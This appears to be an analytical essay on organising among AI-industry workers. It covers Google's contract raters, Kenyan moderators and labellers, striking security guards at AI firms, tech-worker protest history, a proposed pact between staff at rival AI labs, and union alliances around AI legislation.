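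Raters also complained that they had too little time to do the job properly. They told the Guardian in September 2025 that the time allowed for some tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which they might have to read, fact-check and score several hundred words. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on American data workers more generally, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for evaluating workers, as well as low pay and unpaid training.

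The raters organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits contract workers as well as Google's own employees. In February 2025 a complaint to the labour board accused their employer, GlobalLogic, of illegally silencing discussion of pay. The company fired Levario that month, as conflict over the union campaign grew. In April other employees published a letter that again demanded more equal pay.

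In August, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers said the layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, and some filed complaints of retaliation. Google told Wired that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions.

The workers' explanation fits Levario's dismissal better than it fits the mass layoff. Dismissing more than 200 people would be a drastic way to remove a few organisers, and GlobalLogic may also have needed fewer raters. Wired reported that internal documents suggested the company was using the raters' work to build an automatic rating system. In April 2026, more than 600 former Oracle employees signed a letter asking for more severance pay and longer healthcare cover. Bansal reports that they similarly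 believed Oracle had used them to train AI systems before laying them off. Even if GlobalLogic acted only to save money, the layoff made organising riskier for everyone who remained.

The raters had little prospect of quick legal help, because the labour board could not issue decisions for most of 2025. Fortune notes that even a functioning board cannot impose punitive damages. An employer that illegally fires an organiser might eventually owe back pay, which is a small cost to a large company for ending a union campaign.

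There is no sign that the GlobalLogic campaign won equal pay or longer time limits. The Alphabet Workers Union says its earlier campaign helped raise pay for raters at Appen, another Google supplier, from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14 in early 2023. But Google ended its contract with Appen a year later, so those raters also lost their Google work.

### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

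Moderators in Kenya have had more success holding the customer responsible for its supplier's conduct. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama's office in Nairobi, tried to organise his colleagues in 2019, and Sama fired him. His organising gave Time a story to report, but Sama raised its moderators' pay, by 30 to 50%, only in the weeks after the article appeared in February 2022.

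Motaung sued Sama and Meta that May. In January 2023 Sama said it would stop moderating content and cut about 260 jobs. More than 180 moderators then went to court, arguing that the layoffs were punishment for organising and that Majorel, the new supplier, had refused to hire them.

In June 2023 a Kenyan judge provisionally ruled that Meta was the moderators' main employer because the work and the digital workspace belonged to Meta. This reasoning was more favourable to contract workers than that in the YouTube Music case, where workers needed evidence that Google directly controlled their conditions. In September 2024 an appeal court confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta, but it did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

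A psychiatrist at Kenya's main public hospital examined 144 of the moderators for the case and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators were suing and had chosen to be examined, so the diagnoses do not show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. But the number of diagnoses is hard to dismiss, given that many of these moderators had spent years watching killings and sexual abuse.

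On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Data labellers in Kenya launched an association in early 2025. Its demands included fair pay, proper contracts and mental health support. In April 2025, unions from several countries met in Nairobi and formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. The alliance has called for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, a living wage and counselling that continues after a moderator leaves.

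A company can easily avoid a union in one country by moving the work to another. After the Kenyan lawsuits, Meta's moderation work went to a supplier in Ghana, where moderators soon described similar trauma. An international alliance could make such moves less useful if unions insisted on the same terms everywhere. So far the alliance's standards are only demands, which technology companies can ignore unless a law or contract makes them binding.

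American moderators have won more specific protections through the courts. In a 2020 settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. It also agreed to change the moderators' software to mute videos by default and let them watch in black and white. These changes made the work somewhat safer but did not affect what Facebook's users saw.

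The Kenyan case that comes closest to a refusal to build an AI system was a decision by Sama's managers. Time reported that Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over collecting sexual and violent images. Some of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. In July 2023, long after the work had ended, several former labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions.

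### The guards at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In late August 2026, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because its security supplier, Allied Universal, had warned of a possible strike by guards. The guards' union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, said it had not threatened a strike on those days or held a vote to authorise one, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*.

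The union represents about 14,000 security officers in California. They guard the offices of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but work for suppliers such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld. KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026) describes an April rally where guards called for better pay, training and working conditions. They also supported a state bill to review guards' pay and set training standards, according to the campaign group Stand for Security.

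The guards' employers first offered a raise of 25 cents an hour in 2027 and nothing for the next three years, according to the union in Random Lengths News' *A Fight for Dignity* (2026). World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商* reports that by mid-September they were offering 65 cents over two years. That would have been a raise of about 3% on the median California guard's wage of $20.09 an hour. The union wanted a path to $30, a raise of nearly 50%. Only about half of guards had health insurance through their employer, and turnover was 91.6% in 2024.

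On 2 September the union authorised a strike, and its officers marched past the OpenAI and Anthropic offices to announce it (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The crowd numbered about 80 guards and union representatives (Jones, *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, 2026).

The union accused some employers of bargaining in bad faith, spying on workers and punishing them. It therefore called its action an unfair-labour-practice strike. If the Board agreed, the employers could not permanently replace the guards.

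Talks on 17 September ran overnight and failed, and the strike began the next morning. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that thousands of guards walked out across California in a dispute with 15 suppliers and other employers. World Journal's *爭取時薪30元 舊金山市中心保安大罷工* reports that the San Francisco strike was concentrated at a few downtown properties and that not all of the union's guards there left their posts. It names Salesforce and several banks as large tenants of those properties, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

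It is unclear whether the strike has led to a better offer, but the union has shown that it can sustain a long campaign. An earlier campaign by guards at Facebook, Google and other Silicon Valley companies took more than five years to win a first contract, with higher pay, larger health contributions and paid holidays, according to Working Partnerships USA's *A big win for Silicon Valley security officers*.

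The guards did not ask for any change to an AI system. But Anthropic's two days of remote work show that guards can disrupt an AI company outside their pay talks. The disruption was mild, because Anthropic required staff to be in the office only about a quarter of the time and they could do much of their work elsewhere. A strike would probably matter more at a site that people cannot run from home, or after a serious threat to staff. Someone reportedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April, and a company worried about such attacks may not want to go without guards.

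### What do these workers know about faults?

Raters read many of a model's bad answers one at a time, while managers tend to see averages. Suppose raters check 10,000 answers and find 20 dangerous mistakes, all about drug doses. The overall failure rate of 0.2% might look acceptable, but the raters who handled the medical questions would know that the model was unsafe for questions about drug doses.

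Gulf News quotes a GlobalLogic rater named Alex, who compared the job to a lifeguard's and said that engineers do not have time to refine the AI without raters' feedback. Raters can overestimate what they know, because each sees a small sample and engineers may already have found the same fault or fixed it in a newer version. Google has said that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly change its models.

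Time limits make raters' scores less reliable, and managers may not notice. If the limit falls from 30 minutes per task to 15, a rater can finish 32 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of 16. The company receives twice as many scores but cannot tell from a score whether the rater had time to check the facts. Raters also lost one way of admitting uncertainty. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had told them to stop skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know.

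Help-desk contractors have a different kind of knowledge, which comes from years of work on the same product. In 2023, Google and Accenture planned to cut most of the jobs on a Google Help team and move the work overseas. Kirk, a trainer on the team, told Fortune that the new workers would have to rush through their training and that the loss of experience would cause "irrevocable damage" to the quality of the content. Kirk had an interest in saving the team's jobs, but was also well placed to know how long the training took.

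Guards notice weaknesses in physical security. Tejinder Singh, a union negotiator who works nights at Google's campus in Mountain View, told World Journal that one or two guards sometimes had to cover 10 to 15 buildings. Singh said an intruder once broke in during a shift change and stole laptops. More guards would improve working conditions and help protect the company's technology, so Google has its own reason to take complaints about understaffing seriously.

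When contract workers report a fault, the report usually goes first to the supplier that employs them. A supplier that passes on bad news about its own work risks losing the contract, and one that tells its customer the deadlines are too short may lose the work to a competitor that promises to meet them. A warning can therefore fail to reach the customer even if neither company is dishonest.

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who worked on Google's Bard chatbot, wrote to Congress that the pace of work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. About two weeks later Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters who had campaigned for better conditions. The workers said this was retaliation, while Appen blamed business conditions. There is no public evidence that the letter changed Bard, and two years later GlobalLogic's raters were making much the same complaint about its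 successor, Gemini.

American labour law was more likely to protect the letter than a warning about the product alone, because the letter connected the raters' deadlines to the product's quality. California's SB 53 would probably not help a rater who works for a supplier. Under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a rater could report a substantial danger without first proving who their employer was.

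## Can different occupations and companies unite against a risky deployment?

Raters may be the first to see that a model gives dangerous answers, but researchers and engineers are much better placed to delay its release, so the two groups could achieve more together than alone. An alliance across companies could also make it harder for a rival to release a similar model. Tech workers have formed both kinds of alliance, though these have done more to improve pay and working conditions than to change what companies build.

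### What past protests have in common

Most research on these protests relies on the archive of Collective Action in Tech, a project that also aims to help workers organise. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan built the archive by searching news reports for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee". Each entry records a protest by at least two current or recent tech workers over a cause that matters outside their company. The archive counts drivers, contractors and academics as tech workers, but Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) left out the games and digital media industries.

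The archive records publicity better than influence. If a few engineers quietly persuaded a manager to drop a project, the archive would probably not include it. Its founders searched only in English, and seven American companies account for 58% of the actions it lists up to 2020. It also lacks the protests of the past three years, because it was last updated in March 2023.

Workers took more than 300 actions between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of those 25 were protests against particular contracts. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) divides the people involved into "designers", who build or apply AI systems, and "trainers", who supply data, do work the AI cannot, or are managed by an algorithm. Trainers were more likely than designers to protest because a system harmed them. In 2019, for instance, Instacart's shoppers objected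 that its algorithms were cutting their pay. Designers more often objected to how a customer would use something they had made.

Designers and trainers worked together to improve how employers treated trainers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2014, 262 workers and academics signed ethical guidelines for researchers who hired people through the site. In 2017, some of the workers helped Stanford researchers build a better-paying alternative. The letters against military and police contracts, however, came mainly from designers.

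*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) sorted 150 actions from the archive's "ethics" entries up to 2021, using a political scientist's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Just under half (73) were letters and petitions. Another 11 were protest strikes, but the archive has no example of a strike by most of a company's workforce. About half of the white-collar entries had the ethics label, compared with fewer than one in ten of the blue-collar entries.

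In 2017 and 2018, as few as 1 to 3% of a company's staff could sometimes win by causing bad publicity. Boag and colleagues think companies then learned that they could wait for the publicity to pass. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, also concludes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies punish more protesters and sign contracts that staff pressure cannot end. Abdalla found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers up to March 2025. The number peaked in the late 2010s, and the decline since then could partly reflect editors' choices about what to cover.

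Boag and colleagues draw on the union organiser Jane McAlevey, who distinguished mobilising people who already agree from organising, or winning over those who do not. In her view, a demand that costs the employer little may need only a vocal minority, while an expensive one usually needs most of the workforce. The exception is a department that everyone else depends on. At one American pork plant, the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the whole production line. The archive's closest equivalent is the nine Google engineers who refused to build a security feature for military work, although colleagues could probably have built the feature.

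Contract workers could gain a lot from the support of such a team. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), a study of 71 incidents in which AI harmed workers, found that people with recognised expertise or scarce skills were generally more likely to get the problem fixed, while others more often had to rely on courts or regulators. The study covers harm to the workers themselves, so it is limited evidence about dangers to the public, but raters who want more time to check a model's answers are in much the same position.

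### From social causes to labour activism

Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that they have organised in three waves. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested over social issues such as immigration policy, government contracts and discrimination. Managers often ignored them or retaliated, which convinced many workers that their bosses had different goals. In the second wave, from 2019 to 2022, workers paid more attention to their own position, for example by forming unions, sharing salary information and demanding that companies rehire fired workers. Mazo thinks the current wave is different because layoffs since late 2022 and the prospect of automation have made tech workers much less secure.

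Protests fell in 2021, which the archive's founders attribute to a change in the kind of action, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). Anway says there were still nearly 70 actions that year, compared with one in 2012.

In a statistical analysis, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that people at a company were more likely to organise over pay and conditions six months to a year after a protest there over a social cause. Their explanation is that protesting together builds trust among colleagues and brings them into conflict with management. *Tech Worker Organizing* (Tan, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the shift towards labour activism between 2017 and 2022 to the growth of organising networks and skills, and finds that the industry's downturn did not cause it.

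Staff at Google DeepMind followed this pattern, petitioning over military work before they sought union recognition. The first protest may not cause the second, because some companies may just have more rebellious staff. But if Tan and colleagues are right, even a failed petition can be useful, because the people who signed it have found each other.

### Employees and contractors at Google

In November 2018 more than 20,000 Google workers walked out after the press reported that the company had paid $90 million to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. One of their demands was that temporary staff, vendors and contractors, as well as employees, have a safe way to report harassment. In February 2019 Google stopped making its own employees take disputes to private arbitration, but it did not require its suppliers to do the same.

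Contract workers gained more that spring. After Google cut short the contracts of many people on the team that wrote its digital assistant's lines, more than 900 workers signed a letter supporting them. In April Google announced that its American suppliers would have to provide health insurance, paid parental leave and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. But some of Appen's raters still earned well below $15 an hour for years.

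The Alphabet Workers Union, which hundreds of employees launched in January 2021, turned this sort of cooperation between employees and contract workers into a permanent organisation. It is a minority union, so it can organise without first proving that most staff support it, but Google has no general duty to bargain with it. Accountable Tech put Google's workforce at 260,000 employees and contractors that year, so even 1,000 members would have been less than half of 1%.

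A minority union is still well suited to an alliance. An engineer and a rater can both join it, even though a labour board would probably not put them in the same bargaining unit. The union can also campaign about a product without waiting for a contract negotiation. It has helped some groups of contractors, including the YouTube Music team, seek formal recognition separately.

For now, though, job security comes first. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. The union was asking Google to offer voluntary redundancy before forcing anyone out, to end quotas for performance ratings, and to protect staff on visas. Once staff know how the company will handle their jobs, Freedman said, "then we can start making more powerful demands". Starting with job security is a sensible way to recruit frightened colleagues, but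 if AI keeps taking over engineers' work, they may have less leverage by the time they make those demands.

### Campaigns across several companies

The earliest large pledge across companies came in December 2016, after Donald Trump had said he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States. Boag and colleagues report that 2,843 tech workers promised not to help build databases that could target people by religion or national origin. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company to have publicly refused to help with such a registry. Afterward, other companies, including Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, made similar commitments, and each announcement made the next one easier.

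Boag and colleagues count this as a success, but it was an easy case. The proposal was unpopular, the companies do not seem to have had a contract to give up, and the administration never pursued the registry. Companies may have been willing to refuse anyway. The pledge still shows that staff at competing firms can quickly agree on a clear limit if their employers have little to lose by refusing.

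No Tech for Apartheid brings together outside groups such as Jewish Voice for Peace and workers at Google and Amazon, which jointly hold Israel's Project Nimbus cloud contract. Targeting both companies makes sense, because if only one withdrew, the other could take over its work. But the two workforces have not applied equal pressure at the same time. Most signatures on the 2021 letter came from Amazon, and the 2024 sit-ins were at Google. Neither company has left the contract, though the outside groups have helped the campaign survive the dismissals at Google.

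The Tech Workers Coalition has focused on bringing different occupations together. According to The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity*, it grew out of a friendship between a computer engineer and a cafeteria worker in 2014, and it welcomes everyone from coders to janitors. One volunteer, a former product manager, believed that well-paid engineers would join lower-paid workers once they saw the threat to their own jobs. Layoffs have made this more plausible. The coalition is not a union and cannot bargain for anyone, but the friendships it encourages could help in a dispute, because an engineer who knows the guards and cafeteria staff is more likely to hear about their strike before it starts and to ask colleagues to support it.

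### A pact between staff at rival developers

In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed a more ambitious alliance, in which staff at rival AI developers would form union-like bodies and jointly refuse dangerous work. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping interested employees and looking into ways to organise.

An organization could start with a handful of people at each company, who might call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. The blog suggests that they first focus on the automation of AI research, which could attract colleagues who worry about their jobs but not about catastrophe. Members would then contact their counterparts elsewhere.

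The blog's main example is a pact between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic not to build "looped transformers", whose reasoning is harder to monitor. If the pact held, other companies might adopt the same limit, or governments might write it into law. In an extreme case, the groups could negotiate the beginnings of a pause in AI development, to the extent that labour and antitrust law allowed.

A refusal can stop the work only if it includes enough of the people who can build the disputed model. If a company had 40 such people and could manage with 25, at least 16 would have to refuse. A staff group with 500 members could not stop the work if only five of them were among those 40, while a group of 20 could if at least 16 were. Signatures on open letters are therefore little evidence of whether a refusal would work.

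Each group also has to trust the other. If each has a 70% chance of keeping its promise to refuse, and they decide independently, both will keep it only 49% of the time. With three groups, the chance falls to 34%. The odds would improve if seeing others refuse made people braver, but worsen if one group suspected the other of giving in.

Such suspicion would be hard to dispel, because staff cannot normally tell people at a rival company what they are building. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that even talking to outside safety experts can put jobs at risk. A pact would work better for a decision that outsiders can observe, such as a product release or a public contract, than for a secret change to a model's design. Staff could also ask the companies to let an independent evaluator check both sides.

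Experience so far is discouraging. The joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff in February 2026 did not stop OpenAI from signing with the Pentagon within days. Its signatories only made a request, whereas the new groups would threaten to stop work. Such a threat would put much more pressure on a company, but far fewer people are likely to make it than signed the July letter on the pace of AI.

Astral Codex Ten concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build whatever OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff refused to build. An agreement between two leading developers might still delay the work, particularly if the others were months behind. The blog also warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. If it is right, there is little time to build trust, and a company might be able to finish the disputed work with AI agents and a few loyal managers.

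The blog's smaller suggestions look more practical. Staff groups could press companies to keep their September promises, for instance by setting a date for giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. They could also ask how much computing power goes to safety, and object publicly if a company broke its word. This might even help executives who want to be believed, because a promise is more credible when employees can expose a breach.

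The proposal is mainly about researchers, but other staff could strengthen it. Infrastructure engineers could refuse to deploy a disputed model even after researchers had finished it. Sales staff may know which customer is waiting for it, and raters may have evidence that it is unsafe. A group that admitted only researchers would lose this help and find it harder to claim to speak for the company's workforce.

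### What divides possible allies

AI staff organise for very different reasons. The law professor Kate Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, describes some who fear military uses, others who fear for jobs, and others who worry about privacy. Of the 153 actions in the newspaper reports that Abdalla collected, 43 were over pay, benefits or employment status, 24 concerned diversity or identity, and 22 concerned Palestinians or war.

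Workers' aims can conflict. A military contract that horrifies one engineer may protect another's job. Someone who believes advanced AI could kill everyone may see a dispute about cloud services as a distraction, or want democratic governments to have the best AI systems.

Politics can divide workers who agree about the technology. Two engineers may both oppose using a chatbot to choose bombing targets but disagree bitterly about Israel. If a union takes a side on Israel, it will probably gain some very committed members and lose others who would have supported a general rule on weapons.

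Protesting is riskier for some workers than for others. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This makes it much harder to join a protest that might end in dismissal. A senior researcher with valuable shares could live without a salary for a while, but a guard on $20 an hour may not be able to go without a week's pay.

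Smith (2026) argues in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that tech workers need new ways of organising that go beyond labour law and shop-floor issues. A wider agenda could attract people who care little about their own pay, but each added cause also gives some workers a reason not to join. Kaitlin Cort, who founded a group for tech workers affected by AI, told Bansal that "every company is kind of different" and that workers are at very different stages of organising.

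A demand about how a company releases its models might hold an alliance together better than one about a war or the future of humanity. For example, staff could ask a company not to release a model until raters had spent an agreed amount of time on each answer and independent testers had reported their findings. Raters would get a manageable workload, safety researchers would get better evidence, and support staff might face fewer complaints from people the model had harmed. Engineers could sign it regardless of their views on the Pentagon. But the demand wouldn't stop the company from providing a model that passed every test to a customer many of the staff oppose.

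### Unions that benefit from AI's growth

Some of the most powerful unions have good reason to want AI companies to grow. OpenAI has an agreement with the building trades unions, whose members include the electricians and pipefitters who build data centres. Its planned site in Michigan alone was expected to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. If AI development slowed, there would probably be fewer such jobs.

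Construction workers could in principle put more pressure on an AI developer than most of its own staff, because the company cannot train a larger model without a building for the computers. Sydney's builders' labourers used that kind of power in the 1970s, but during a building boom, when they could usually find other jobs. It would be much harder to persuade electricians to give up well-paid work because of what a future model might do, especially if the people asking are software engineers who earn several times as much.

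Other unions have made agreements over training and workers' influence on AI. In 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, partnered with Microsoft, which promised to listen to workers' views when developing AI and agreed on a framework for staying neutral if its workers wanted to unionise. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

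A union can still criticise its partners under these agreements, and may even get a chance to raise problems early, as Norwegian unions did when they won a say in the design of computer systems. But a union that relies on a developer for jobs or training money could lose them in a public fight. AI staff who want outside support against a risky release may do better with unions whose members face the risk directly, such as nurses whose hospital plans to use the model.

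### Alliances in legislatures

A law can bind every developer in a state at once, which no agreement between two groups of staff can do. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came close to doing this. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

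The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it focused on the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways. A year later he signed SB 53, which binds large developers but relies mainly on transparency. The employees who supported the first bill may have helped keep attention on the issue, though many other people also campaigned for a new law.

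California's unions put more effort into SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the state's labour federation sponsored. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and required them to tell workers when they used such systems. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its rules were so broad that they would cover even harmless tools. The bill would have limited how an AI developer used AI to manage its own employees, but not which models it could build or release.

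In 2025, the union federation AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, a large transport union, opposed a clause in a federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Many state officials and child-safety groups opposed it too. House Republicans had passed the bill with the clause, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The vote put no new duties on developers, but it left states free to impose them, and California did so that September with SB 53.

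In July 2025, a coalition of more than 90 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and environmental groups, published a People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the coalition wanted to counter President Trump's plan, which it accused technology companies of writing. Such different groups could more easily agree that companies should have less influence over AI policy than agree on which AI systems a company should not release.
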